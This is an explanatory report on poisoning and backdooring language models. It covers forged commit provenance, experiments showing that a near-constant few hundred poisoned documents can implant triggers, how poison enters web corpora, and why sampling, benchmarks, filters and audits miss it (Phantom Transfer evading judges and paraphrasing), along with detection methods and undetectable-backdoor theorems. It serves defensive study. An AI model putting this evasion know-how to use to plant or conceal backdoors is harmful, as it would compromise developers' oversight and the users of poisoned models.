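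Git doesn't check the author name, email address or date recorded with a commit. The name and email address are whatever the user enters in Git's settings, and the date normally comes from the computer's clock, though the user can change it. A stranger can therefore create a repository today in which a respected programmer appears to have written all the code in 2018. Hosting sites such as GitHub use the email address to link a commit to a user's profile, so the programmer's name and picture may appear beside code they have never seen. The stranger doesn't gain access to the programmer's own repositories, but someone who copies the fake one for training may not notice that it is fake.

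The commit's hash doesn't expose this fabricated lineage, because Git computes the hash after the author has entered the false details. Programmers can sign their commits, and GitHub marks a commit as verified if the signature matches a key registered to the account. This makes it much harder to impersonate someone whose key the attacker doesn't have. The signature doesn't prove when the commit was made, because the signer also chooses the date. The hosting site's log of when it received the commit, or an archive that copied the repository in 2018, would be better evidence of age.

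A training pipeline that kept only signed commits would discard a great deal of good code, including most of what people wrote before signing became easy, because many honest programmers have never signed a commit. A patient attacker could still pass this filter by opening an account under an invented name, registering a key and signing everything.

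## How little poisoned data is enough, and why sampling and testing miss it

An attacker who gets data past all these checks still needs enough of it to change the model. Researchers who poisoned large language models used to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. That would make the largest models the safest, because they train on the most text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

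*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents could be enough for an attack on a language model. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

### Seventy-two training runs

Souly and colleagues trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had recommended for making the best use of a fixed amount of computing. The smallest model read 12 billion tokens and the largest 260 billion. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that ratio, which made eight combinations of model and dataset size. For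 each combination, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data, and they trained three models with each number of poisoned documents, for a total of 72.

The backdoor made a model output gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. Gibberish does little harm, but the researchers could measure it without further training. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens.

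They measured gibberish by its *perplexity*, which is high when a model finds text hard to predict. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to token i. If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as if the model had chosen among 20 equally likely tokens each time. The researchers had each model continue 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the results. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text had by then become noticeably worse.

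With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. In Anthropic's published charts, it ended at about 240 for the smallest model and at roughly 400 or more for the others. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

The 250 documents contained 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 tokens. For the largest model, that is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

Poison made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's 12 billion training tokens. That was about 22 times the share in the larger model's data, yet the poison had a slightly weaker effect on the smallest model.

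The true minimum may be below 250. Anthropic's charts show that the behaviour of the two largest models began to change after they had been trained on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, so the runs with 100 documents may have had slightly too few. Souly and colleagues did not test any number between 100 and 250.

### Number against percentage

Souly and colleagues also tested the result on a different behaviour, using a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its original training. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack had similar success rates in models that had seen the same number of poisoned examples. Each poisoned example was less effective when many were packed into one *batch*, the group of examples a model processes before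 each adjustment of its parameters. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the backdoor.

They found much the same in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present, while varying the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to the results gives the attack success rate as

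0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. As β grows, the exponent shrinks towards zero and n stops mattering. For a success rate of 80%, the formula requires about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in a dataset of 100,000. It is only a rough summary, since it caps success at 86% and one of the models reached 96%. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit as well.

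The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, using the switch to German. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 examples or 100,000. Ninety examples are 9% of the smaller dataset and 0.09% of the larger. In datasets of 1,000 examples, the number needed ranged from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the parameters. A developer therefore can't assume that 250, or any other number, holds for every way of training.

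Perhaps clean data dilutes a backdoor so little because it almost never contains the trigger, so nothing in it contradicts what the poisoned examples teach. The simulated attack on LAION-400M likewise needed only 1,000 pictures among 408 million. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data with clean data can even strengthen its effect, but the effect vanished when the researchers replaced all the clean number sequences in their dataset with general instructions and answers. The effect of another attack, Phantom Transfer, depends on the percentage of poisoned data rather than the absolute number.

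### Backdoors that fade

Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. When Souly and colleagues trained the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the attack success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poison. In the Llama experiments, they put all the poison at the start of fine-tuning, and after 100,000 subsequent clean examples the attack almost never worked.

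They also imitated safety training on a small scale by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the attack success rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and the full set brought it close to zero for Pythia. But this training directly targeted the backdoor's behaviour. A developer who doesn't know what a backdoor does would have to rely on ordinary safety training, which might not cover it.

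Later experiments have had mixed results using ordinary training to counter poisoning. Two tested preference training, which shows a model pairs of answers and teaches it to favour the better one. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2% of a fine-tuning set produced a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, and clean preference training then deactivated it. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), a different attack still worked more than half the time after training on 10,000 clean preference examples, and that training also made the model worse at reasoning. The two attacks differ too much to show which result is more typical.

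### A harder test in 2026

The 2025 experiment leaves three large gaps. Its backdoor was nearly harmless, its largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones, and the models trained from scratch did not get the full post-training that a commercial model receives. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed the first and third. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent run a command chosen by the attacker.

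The researchers tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it, and the other was ordinary text that a victim's own request might contain. They let each agent try every task 32 times and counted an attack as successful if at least one attempt included the command. The table gives the results for the largest model.

| Poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens | Rare trigger | Ordinary trigger |
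|---|---|---|
| 250 | Not tested | 0.0% |
| 2,500 | 1.4% | Not tested |
| 50,000 | 0.8% | Not tested |
| About 500,000 (0.1% of tokens) | 10.5% | 92.7% |

On a single attempt, the rates in the last row fall to 1.8% and 50.9%. In the smaller models, 250 documents also gave 0% with either trigger.

So 250 documents were far too few for this attack. The comparison with Souly and colleagues is a little unfair, because the documents used by Hu and colleagues averaged only about 200 tokens. Their runs with 2,500 documents are a closer match in total text, and the best of those reached 1.4%. Hu and colleagues also both changed the payload and added full post-training, so the experiment can't show which of the two made the attack harder.

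The results from Hu and colleagues also don't settle whether the success of a harder attack depends on the number of poisoned documents or their percentage. With 50,000 poisoned documents, the attack succeeded 20.8% of the time on a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens, but only 0.8% of the time on the larger model in the table, trained on 100 billion. The difference in percentage may explain this gap, but so may chance, because these were single runs and the 1.7-billion-parameter models averaged only 4.0% with ten times as many poisoned documents at a higher percentage. When the poison was fixed at 0.1%, larger models were consistently more vulnerable. For the ordinary trigger, success rose from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% and then 92.7% as model size increased. If that trend continues, commercial models are more vulnerable than these results suggest, but Hu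 and colleagues tested models only up to 4 billion parameters, while Souly and colleagues went up to 13 billion.

### Getting 250 documents into the corpus

The 250 documents have to be in the finished training set, and most text on the web never gets that far. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the losses for text posted as comments on other people's web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the crawled pages they examined. In a simulation, 71.9% of inserted comments survived the extraction of plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters of an openly documented pipeline. The chance of getting through all three stages is

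0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the corpus. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million pages and consider this feasible with automated posting. They count pages without comment sections as failed attempts, although an attacker could skip those, and they leave out the spam controls that real sites use. Their comments averaged under 40 words, so 250 of them contain far less poisoned text than the 250 documents in the 2025 experiment.

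Some developers rewrite web text with a language model before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this rewriting removed the kind of gibberish Souly and colleagues had used, but kept about two-thirds of the poisoned claims written as ordinary sentences. In their training runs, such claims made models favour one company over its rival. The effect shrank sharply after fine-tuning on clean data, particularly in the larger models.

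### Reading a random sample

A developer might hope to find poison by reading part of the data. Suppose that a corpus holds N documents, k of them poisoned, and that someone reads n chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one poisoned document is

1 − (1 − k/N)ⁿ

If the documents average 1,000 tokens, a corpus of 260 billion tokens has 260 million documents. With 250 of them poisoned, reading 100,000 gives

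1 − (1 − 250/260,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.09

or a 9% chance. At one document a minute, that is about ten months of full-time work for one person. Setting the formula equal to 0.95 and solving for n shows that a 95% chance requires reading about 3.1 million documents, which would take the same person roughly 26 years.

| Poisoned documents | Total documents | Documents to read for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
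| 260,000 (0.1%) | 260 million | About 3,000 |
| 2,500 | 260 million | About 310,000 |
| 250 | 260 million | About 3.1 million |
| 90 | 100,000 (a fine-tuning set) | About 3,300 |

Under the old assumption of 0.1%, sampling would have worked well. A team could read 3,000 documents in a few weeks, and the sample would not need to grow with the corpus. But if the attacker needs only a fixed number of documents, a corpus ten times as large takes ten times as much reading. Sampling is still practical for the fine-tuning set in the last row, and a team could read a set of 1,000 examples in full.

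A developer who found one poisoned document could then search the whole corpus for similar text. But these figures assume that readers recognise poison on sight. If they recognised only one poisoned document in ten, they would have to read ten times as many documents. Random gibberish is easy to spot, but Hu and colleagues got their best results from documents that looked like routine technical writing and stated the attacker's rule as a fact. A reader could easily mistake one of these for an honest web page.

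### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Testing the finished model has a different weakness. As with Dahme's relabelled trucks, the score can fall by no more than the share of the test affected, which here is the share of prompts that contain the trigger. When only the attacker knows the trigger, that share is almost certainly zero. If the trigger is three particular tokens in a row from a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance that it starts at any given position in random text is 1 in 10¹⁵, so a test of a million tokens has about a one in a billion chance of containing it. Real text isn't random, but an attacker can choose a sequence that nobody would normally write.

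Standard tests did not reveal the poisoning in these experiments. Souly and colleagues gave a poisoned Pythia model eight standard tests of language and reasoning, and no score differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned averaged 58.5% on general tests after their initial training, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. After post-training, none of the poisoned agents produced the attacker's command on a standard set of ordinary tasks.

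A tester who guesses at triggers has to guess the wording almost exactly. One of the poisoned Llama models refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a similar phrase, but complied with 96% of those with the real trigger. A trigger made of ordinary text could appear in a test by accident, but only if the test prompts resemble the requests of the people the attacker is targeting.

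A more precise measure of general quality probably wouldn't help either. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text at random, without a backdoor, and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity roughly followed

Δ = C × ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share of the data, and C and a depend on the model and how long it has trained. This kind of damage does depend on the percentage. If a were 1, reducing the poison from 0.1% to 0.00016% of the data would make the loss of quality about 600 times smaller. Halder and colleagues studied larger shares than that, so applying their formula here is an extrapolation, but a developer would be unlikely to notice such a small change among the usual differences between training runs.

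### How many false records are too many

In a corpus of 260 million documents, 250 documents are about one in a million. If a developer's provenance records are correct for 99.9% of the corpus, 260,000 documents still have false records, and an attacker would need to control only about one in a thousand of those. Most false records come from carelessness and bring in nothing malicious, but a low error rate gives little protection against someone who falsifies records on purpose.

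The percentage is even less informative when it counts datasets instead of documents, because one record often covers a whole dataset. If a corpus combines 1,000 datasets and one has a fabricated lineage record, 99.9% of the records are true, but all 250 poisoned documents can still enter the corpus through that one dataset.

A developer could limit how many documents each unverified supplier contributes, rather than set an acceptable percentage of false records. A limit of 100 would hold each supplier to the number that failed to create a backdoor in the 2025 experiment. An attacker with three accounts could still supply 300, so the limit works only if the developer can tell that the accounts belong to the same person. The limit is also based on tests of one simple backdoor. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest that a developer could tolerate more poisoned documents of the kind they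 tested, but the developer doesn't know which kind an attacker will use.

A filter that removes 90% of the poison would cut 250 documents to 25. An attacker who expected this could submit 2,500, and writing the extra ones takes little effort. Anthropic argues that attackers have always been limited more by access to the training data than by the number of documents they can insert, since someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make it longer. A tenfold increase is therefore a real obstacle if each document needs its own account or hacked website, but hardly one for a supplier whose whole dataset the developer has already accepted.

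## Detecting poison from the content of the data or the behaviour of the model

A developer who cannot trust a dataset's provenance record can still examine the data. A few people reading a random sample will probably miss a few hundred poisoned documents, but software can rank every document by how suspicious it looks. The developer can also train the model and check its behaviour or internal calculations for signs of poisoning. None of these methods rely on the provenance record, so fabricating it doesn't affect their results.

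### How the main filters work

Suppose that the company with the spam filter has 1,000 messages labelled as ordinary mail. A spammer supplied 50 of them, all advertisements with the same unusual mark. A *word-frequency filter* compares how often each word occurs in these messages and in other text that the company trusts. For each word w, it computes

ratio(w) = f(w in the suspect data) / f(w in the trusted text)

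where f is the word's share of all the words. In practice, developers add a small number to the bottom of the fraction to avoid dividing by zero. The filter removes every message containing a word whose ratio is above some threshold. The mark occurs in 50 messages and almost nowhere else, so its ratio is very high. An attacker who used only common words at their usual rates would get through.

A *language-model judge* reads the examples and flags those that look malicious. It could detect a mislabelled advertisement even if every word in it is common, but only if the problem is visible in the text. A developer can also have a language model paraphrase every example instead of removing any. This assumes that the poison depends on exact wording. Paraphrasing would probably delete the spammer's mark, but the message would still be an advertisement labelled as ordinary mail.

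Other filters use *activations*, the numbers a neural network computes internally as it processes an example. A network trained on the poisoned messages recognises real mail by its content and the marked advertisements by their mark, so the two produce different activations even though they share a label. *Activation clustering* groups the examples with each label by similarity of activations and treats a small, separate group as suspicious.

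Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a related method. Let rᵢ be the list of activations for message i, and let r̄ be the average over all messages with the same label. The method finds the direction v along which the differences rᵢ − r̄ vary most, and gives each message the score

sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

The developer then removes the messages with the highest scores. For example, suppose the network describes each message with two numbers. The first is 1 for half the messages and −1 for the other half, whether or not they are poisoned, so its variance is 1. The second is 0 for real mail and 10 for the marked advertisements, with an average of 0.5 and a variance of 4.75. Because the second number has the larger variance, v points along it. Real mail scores (0 − 0.5)² = 0.25, and the advertisements score (10 − 0.5)² = 90.25.

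The method fails if the poison is too rare or too similar to the rest. If poisoned examples make up a share ε of the data and lie a distance d from the others, they add a variance of

ε(1 − ε)d²

The variation that the poison adds has to exceed the ordinary variation in the data. If the advertisements had a value of 2 instead of 10, they would add only 0.19, so the direction v would follow the other number and every message would score exactly 1. Poison made up 0.00016% of the training data for the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, so d would have to be about 790 times the ordinary spread. The text used to train a language model from scratch also has no labels to divide it into smaller classes.

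### Results on simple backdoors

Tran and colleagues tested spectral signatures on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images with 5,000 in each of ten classes. Just 250 corrupted training examples caused a network to misclassify more than 90% of test images that contained the trigger. Filtering by spectral signature removed many, and often all, of the corrupted examples. After retraining, the error rate on images with the trigger was within 1% of a clean network's.

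*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the same filter on poisoned images that did not show the trigger. Of the 800 images, 100 were poisoned, and the filter could flag up to 135. It found none of the poisoned images in most experiments and almost half in the best one, even though the researchers had limited the search to the class that contained them. The poisoned and genuine images had very similar activations, so no direction separated them.

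In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a word-frequency filter and a language-model judge on several known attacks against language models. In all but the first row of their table, they gave the filters information about the attack that a real developer would not have.

| Poisoned dataset | Found by word frequency | Found by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with an invented word as its trigger | 100% | 100% |
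| Facts that lead a model to adopt Hitler's persona | 100% | 100% |
| Examples about Israeli dishes | 0% | 100% |
| Answers to quiz questions, encoded in the choice of a phrase or a flower | Not tested | 100% |

The judge also flagged 6.0% of the clean examples in the first dataset and almost none in the others. An invented word is easy to catch because an attacker has to repeat it for the model to learn it, and clean text never contains it. The encoded answers are harder to catch because each one looks harmless to a reader who doesn't know the code, but the judge had the code.

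### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues then built an attack that these filters could not stop. It extends *subliminal learning*, in which one model, the *student*, takes on a trait of another, the *teacher*, by training on unrelated text that the teacher wrote. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated the effect in 2025. In one case, a teacher that liked owls wrote strings of numbers, and a student trained on them came to like owls too. Subliminal learning mostly failed when the teacher and student came from different families, such as GPT-4o and Qwen, perhaps because it depends on both models starting from the same parameters. An attacker would then need to know which model the victim was training.

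Phantom Transfer works across model families. The teacher models were Gemma-3-12B, an open model from Google, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each wrote short answers to the requests in Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,000 instructions, while favouring one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers discarded answers that referred to the target or seemed to praise it. Most of the remaining answers were mundane, such as a shortened sentence or a list of camping equipment. They then fine-tuned four student models on the filtered answers: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B.

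Each student answered 50 versions of a question about its favourite country, leader or religion. Across 32 combinations of teacher, student and target, the students named the target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% for students trained on clean short answers. The strength of the attack was hard to predict. With Gemma-3 as the teacher, the rate ranged from 2% for Stalin in OLMo-2 to 92% for Reagan in Gemma-3. GPT-4.1 could not produce an effective pro-Stalin dataset, possibly because its safety training made it less likely to play the part.

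The researchers count 11 defences applied to the data, one of which is a control that removes 10% of the examples at random. They tested six of the 11, including the control, on all four students and all four targets.

| Defence | Average attack success afterwards |
|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 55.7% |
| Word frequency, compared with ordinary Alpaca answers | 51.6% |
| Word frequency, compared with a clean version of the same dataset | 52.8% |
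| Judge that had to work out the attack for itself | 53.3% |
| Judge told exactly how the attack worked | 47.7% |
| Paraphrasing every answer | 35.9% |

The informed judge was given the target, the method, the teacher and examples of answers that revealed the attack, but it removed only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples, depending on the target. The less informed judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, so these rates are no better than false alarms. Some removals made sense, such as a list of party supplies in the pro-UK dataset that included "bin liners", a British term. But most answers contained nothing suspicious, and a one-word answer such as "Madrid" may not carry any sentiment.

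Paraphrasing was the strongest of the six defences. It cut the average attack success rate by about a third, to 35.9%, which is still far above the rate for clean data. For the pro-Reagan attack on GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the success rate from 78% to 24%.

The researchers tried the other five defences only on GPT-4.1 Mini. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and two related methods left attack success rates of 30% to 82%. The fifth was a classifier trained on labelled samples of the actual poison, which no real developer would have. It stopped the pro-Stalin attack completely, but left the other attacks with success rates of 34% to 56%.

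The failure of clustering and spectral signatures is weaker evidence than it appears. In the main experiments, every example in the dataset was poisoned, so there was no clean majority for the poison to stand out from. The researchers also computed the representations with a separate, general-purpose language model, whereas the original methods use a network trained on the poisoned data. The informed judge and the paraphraser required neither a clean majority nor a network trained on the poisoned data, so their failures are more informative.

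### How much control the attacker needs

How well Phantom Transfer works depends on the percentage of examples that are poisoned. In one test, 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. The attack also works better when the examples answer open-ended requests, such as a request for a story. A dataset of 5,000 such answers made the student name the target more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended requests. A supplier who sells a developer a whole fine-tuning set could use this attack, but someone who slips 250 documents into a web crawl could not.

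The supplier's provenance record might even be accurate. It could state that Gemma-3 wrote short answers to the Alpaca requests, and omit only that the model was biased towards a particular politician when it wrote them. A developer could dilute the poison with clean examples, but would need many of them from a more trustworthy source.

Draganov and colleagues also made a backdoored version, in which the student favoured Catholicism mainly when the question mentioned Reagan. Half of the student's 50,000 training examples were clean. The behaviour persisted despite both paraphrasing and filtering by the informed judge.

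Phantom Transfer did not test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern in the data. All the attacks relied on short answers, so a developer who wants a model to write at length would have no use for such a dataset. A fondness for Reagan is also much simpler than the command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues found hard to plant, and nobody has shown that Phantom Transfer can plant a backdoor of that kind.

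### Judging examples by their joint effect

Most of these filters look for oddities in individual examples. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from what the poisoned examples have to achieve together. A small set can change a model only if its examples push the model in the same direction often enough, so they must share a pattern. An attacker can make each example look normal, but removing the shared pattern should also weaken the attack.

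TraceGuard filters datasets of images paired with text. Suppose that an attacker adds photographs of apples with captions about pears. For each photograph, TraceGuard uses CLIP embeddings to find the ten most similar pictures in the dataset, then measures how well the photograph's caption agrees with theirs:

support(i) = average similarity between caption i and the captions of its ten nearest pictures

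Most pictures of apples have captions about apples, so the poisoned photographs get low support. TraceGuard makes the same comparison from captions to pictures and takes four other measurements, including how often a phrase recurs across the dataset and whether deleting a phrase makes a caption fit its neighbours better.

A clean but unusual picture might look suspicious on any one of these measurements, so TraceGuard combines them into five rankings and lists the examples near the top of several. It then refines the list, for instance by adding other examples that contain an uncommon phrase many of the suspects share. The size of the final list depends on where the rankings stop agreeing, so the developer doesn't have to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

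In tests on 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The next best filter, which looks for contradictions between a picture and its text, removed 46.9% of the poisoned examples and 23.0% of the clean ones. When models were trained on the data TraceGuard had filtered, the attack's success rate was at most 1% in 13 cases and at most 10% in 17. One of the 19 attacks had succeeded only 0.02% of the time without any filter, so its low rate afterwards isn't evidence that TraceGuard worked. To check that TraceGuard wasn't succeeding just by removing a lot of data, Li and colleagues removed the same number of examples at random in one test. The attack still worked more than 87% of the time, compared with 4.2% after TraceGuard.

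A developer could probably accept losing 5.4% of the clean data. For LAION-400M, that would be about 22 million pictures, a much smaller share than developers lose when they insist on exact hashes. The missed poison is more worrying. TraceGuard found 91.3% of the poisoned examples in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack's success rate still rose slightly after filtering, from 93.1% to 94.0%. In a separate test, removing every poisoned example cut the success rate to 1.55%, so the few examples TraceGuard missed were enough for the attack to work.

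TraceGuard also works only when a fairly large share of the data is poisoned. When Li and colleagues varied the share for one attack, the filter missed the poison at all four rates they tried below 5%. By comparison, the simulated attacks on LAION-400M each changed 0.00025% of the pictures. TraceGuard also removed 5% to 20% of the examples from datasets with no poison, so a removed example is poor evidence that its contributor did anything wrong.

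Attackers who knew how TraceGuard worked had mixed success. Disguising both pictures and text reduced the share of poison TraceGuard found to 1%, but it also cut the attack's success rate from 87.4% to 8.1%, which supports the idea behind the method. Using two wordings instead of one reduced detection to 12.7% and raised the attack's success rate after filtering from 1.55% to 16.5%. TraceGuard compares pictures with text, so it doesn't apply to a text-only dataset like the one in Phantom Transfer.

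### Questioning the trained model

A conversation with a model may reveal poisoning that was not detected in its training data. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit on student models trained to favour Reagan. They used Petri, a program in which one language model interrogates another and a third grades the conversation. They also asked the students directly about their loyalties, and had the two open models, Gemma-3 and OLMo-2, complete unfinished sentences on that subject.

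Petri barely distinguished the poisoned models from a clean one. On its ten-point scale for behaviour that needs attention, the four poisoned students scored 6.2 to 7.8 with the standard instructions, and a clean Gemma-3 scored 6.4. Direct questions worked much better. A language model that graded the replies concluded that something was wrong in 100% of the tests on poisoned students, but it also did so in 30% of the tests on the clean model, a false alarm rate that would be hard to tolerate in practice. Its explanations mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of the tests on any student, and never for two of the four, so a developer would usually have learned that something was wrong but not what it was.

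The backdoored students were harder to catch. Direct questions raised suspicion 80% of the time for Gemma-3 but only 0% to 20% for the other three, compared with 10% for the clean model. None of the explanations mentioned Reagan or Catholicism. Tests often miss a backdoor when the tester doesn't know its trigger, and having a language model ask the questions doesn't solve this.

### Recovering the trigger

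Some tools try to work out the trigger from the model. Language models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, including poisoned examples. Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner gets a model to reproduce memorised text, looks for strings that recur in it, and checks whether any of them changes the model's output and internal attention patterns in a suspicious way. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so small a sample the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The scanner did less well on six models with a backdoor that made them write insecure code, where the output varies, but it recovered a working trigger for most of them.

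The largest model in that evaluation had 14 billion parameters. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, and it works only if the model has memorised the poison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried it on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence of memorisation (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*).

A scanner doesn't always have to find the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted one also set off harmful responses in its models. But in the Llama model that Souly and colleagues poisoned, a phrase similar to the trigger usually didn't activate the backdoor. Attackers can also train a model so that similar phrases don't activate it, which makes the search harder.

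### Looking inside the model

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that requires no guess about the trigger or the behaviour. It starts with a public model that the developer believes to be clean. The developer trains this model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour and not its hidden one. The developer then gives both models new prompts and computes

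score(x) = sum over all layers of ‖copy's activations on x − suspect's activations on x‖

A high score means the suspect responds to prompt x in a way the copy never learned. Prompts related to the trigger also tend to score highly, so the developer can get a hint of the trigger's subject without finding the trigger itself.

The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts this way for each model. They graded the rankings on a scale where 1 means that the groups most closely related to the backdoor came first. For eight backdoored models, a variant of the score that compares only the direction of the activations gave grades from 0.40 to 0.85, clearly better than the averages of 0.17 to 0.31 for random rankings. The test was easier than a real audit because, although a language model that knew nothing of the backdoors wrote the prompts, the researchers had specified a few groups close to the triggers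 by hand. They expect any large collection of prompts to include some like these, which is plausible for a backdoor about Harry Potter but less so for one triggered by an arbitrary string.

In another test, an attacker trained the suspect model to keep its activations close to those of the public one, but this did not hide the backdoor without weakening it. Someone who only supplies poisoned data would have even less chance of hiding it this way, because they don't control the training objective.

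Other researchers have studied backdoors whose triggers they already knew. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines 1-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models that switch from English to French or German when triggered. Its method splits the models' activations into many features, some of which distinguished prompts with the trigger from others almost perfectly. But a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour, so switching off the feature may leave the backdoor working.

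A detector can miss a backdoor even with full access to the activations if it tests for the wrong thing. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies an 8-billion-parameter model in which a Latin phrase causes a switch from English to French. Simple classifiers that identify the language from the activations still classified it as English through most of the middle and later layers, although the model was already on its way to answering in French. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, however, cites similar classifiers that gave triggered inputs higher scores than ordinary ones more than 99% of the time. Those classifiers were meant to detect when a model was about to misbehave, and their training did not involve the trigger. The models they were tested on had been built for research, so other backdoors may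 not be as easy to detect.

### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical test. They describe a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The company returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it change any decision by slightly altering the application.

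Let h be a model from the honest training procedure, and let h̃ be the company's version. For any application x, the company can use its key to find a nearby application x′ such that

h̃(x′) ≠ h̃(x)

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell whether the bank has received h or h̃.

One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The model treats a few unimportant digits of the application as a possible signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the company's chosen answer, and otherwise it gives the same answer as h. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the two models differ. This works for any classifier, but the guarantee holds only if the bank can query the model and cannot see its internals.

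A stronger construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read all the model's parameters. The company leaves the training algorithm and the data unaltered, and tampers only with the random numbers that the algorithm starts from. Telling these numbers from truly random ones would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe can't feasibly be solved. The proof covers two fairly simple kinds of model and doesn't extend to large language models. However, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) reports that in 2024 Draguns and colleagues wrote cryptographic functions directly into the parameters of a transformer, the design behind most language models.

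The theorem implies that a complete and truthful provenance record for the training data would not protect a developer who downloads a model from a stranger, because the model could be compromised even if the data were clean. The developer would have to verify the training itself, including the source of the random numbers.

It implies much less about poisoned data. Someone who poisons a dataset doesn't choose the random numbers or write the parameters, so they can't use either construction. Goldwasser and colleagues say that data poisoning would probably be detectable in their sense, citing spectral signatures. They don't prove this, and later attacks have evaded spectral signatures. But evading one filter is far easier than evading every efficient test, and direct questions exposed the basic form of Phantom Transfer.

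Kaneko proves that an attacker can't plant a rule that is easy for the model to learn but infeasible for the defender to reconstruct. Suppose an attacker uses m labelled examples to teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers. If the attack works, the training procedure has learned the rule from those examples, so a defender with m labelled examples of their own could run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training will also fail.

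Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on the number in one secret position, the attacker's models reached 86% to 94% accuracy on new sequences and the defender's reached 85% to 93%. When the rule depended on a secret weighting of all 16 numbers, both sides' models stayed at about 50%, the rate for guessing.

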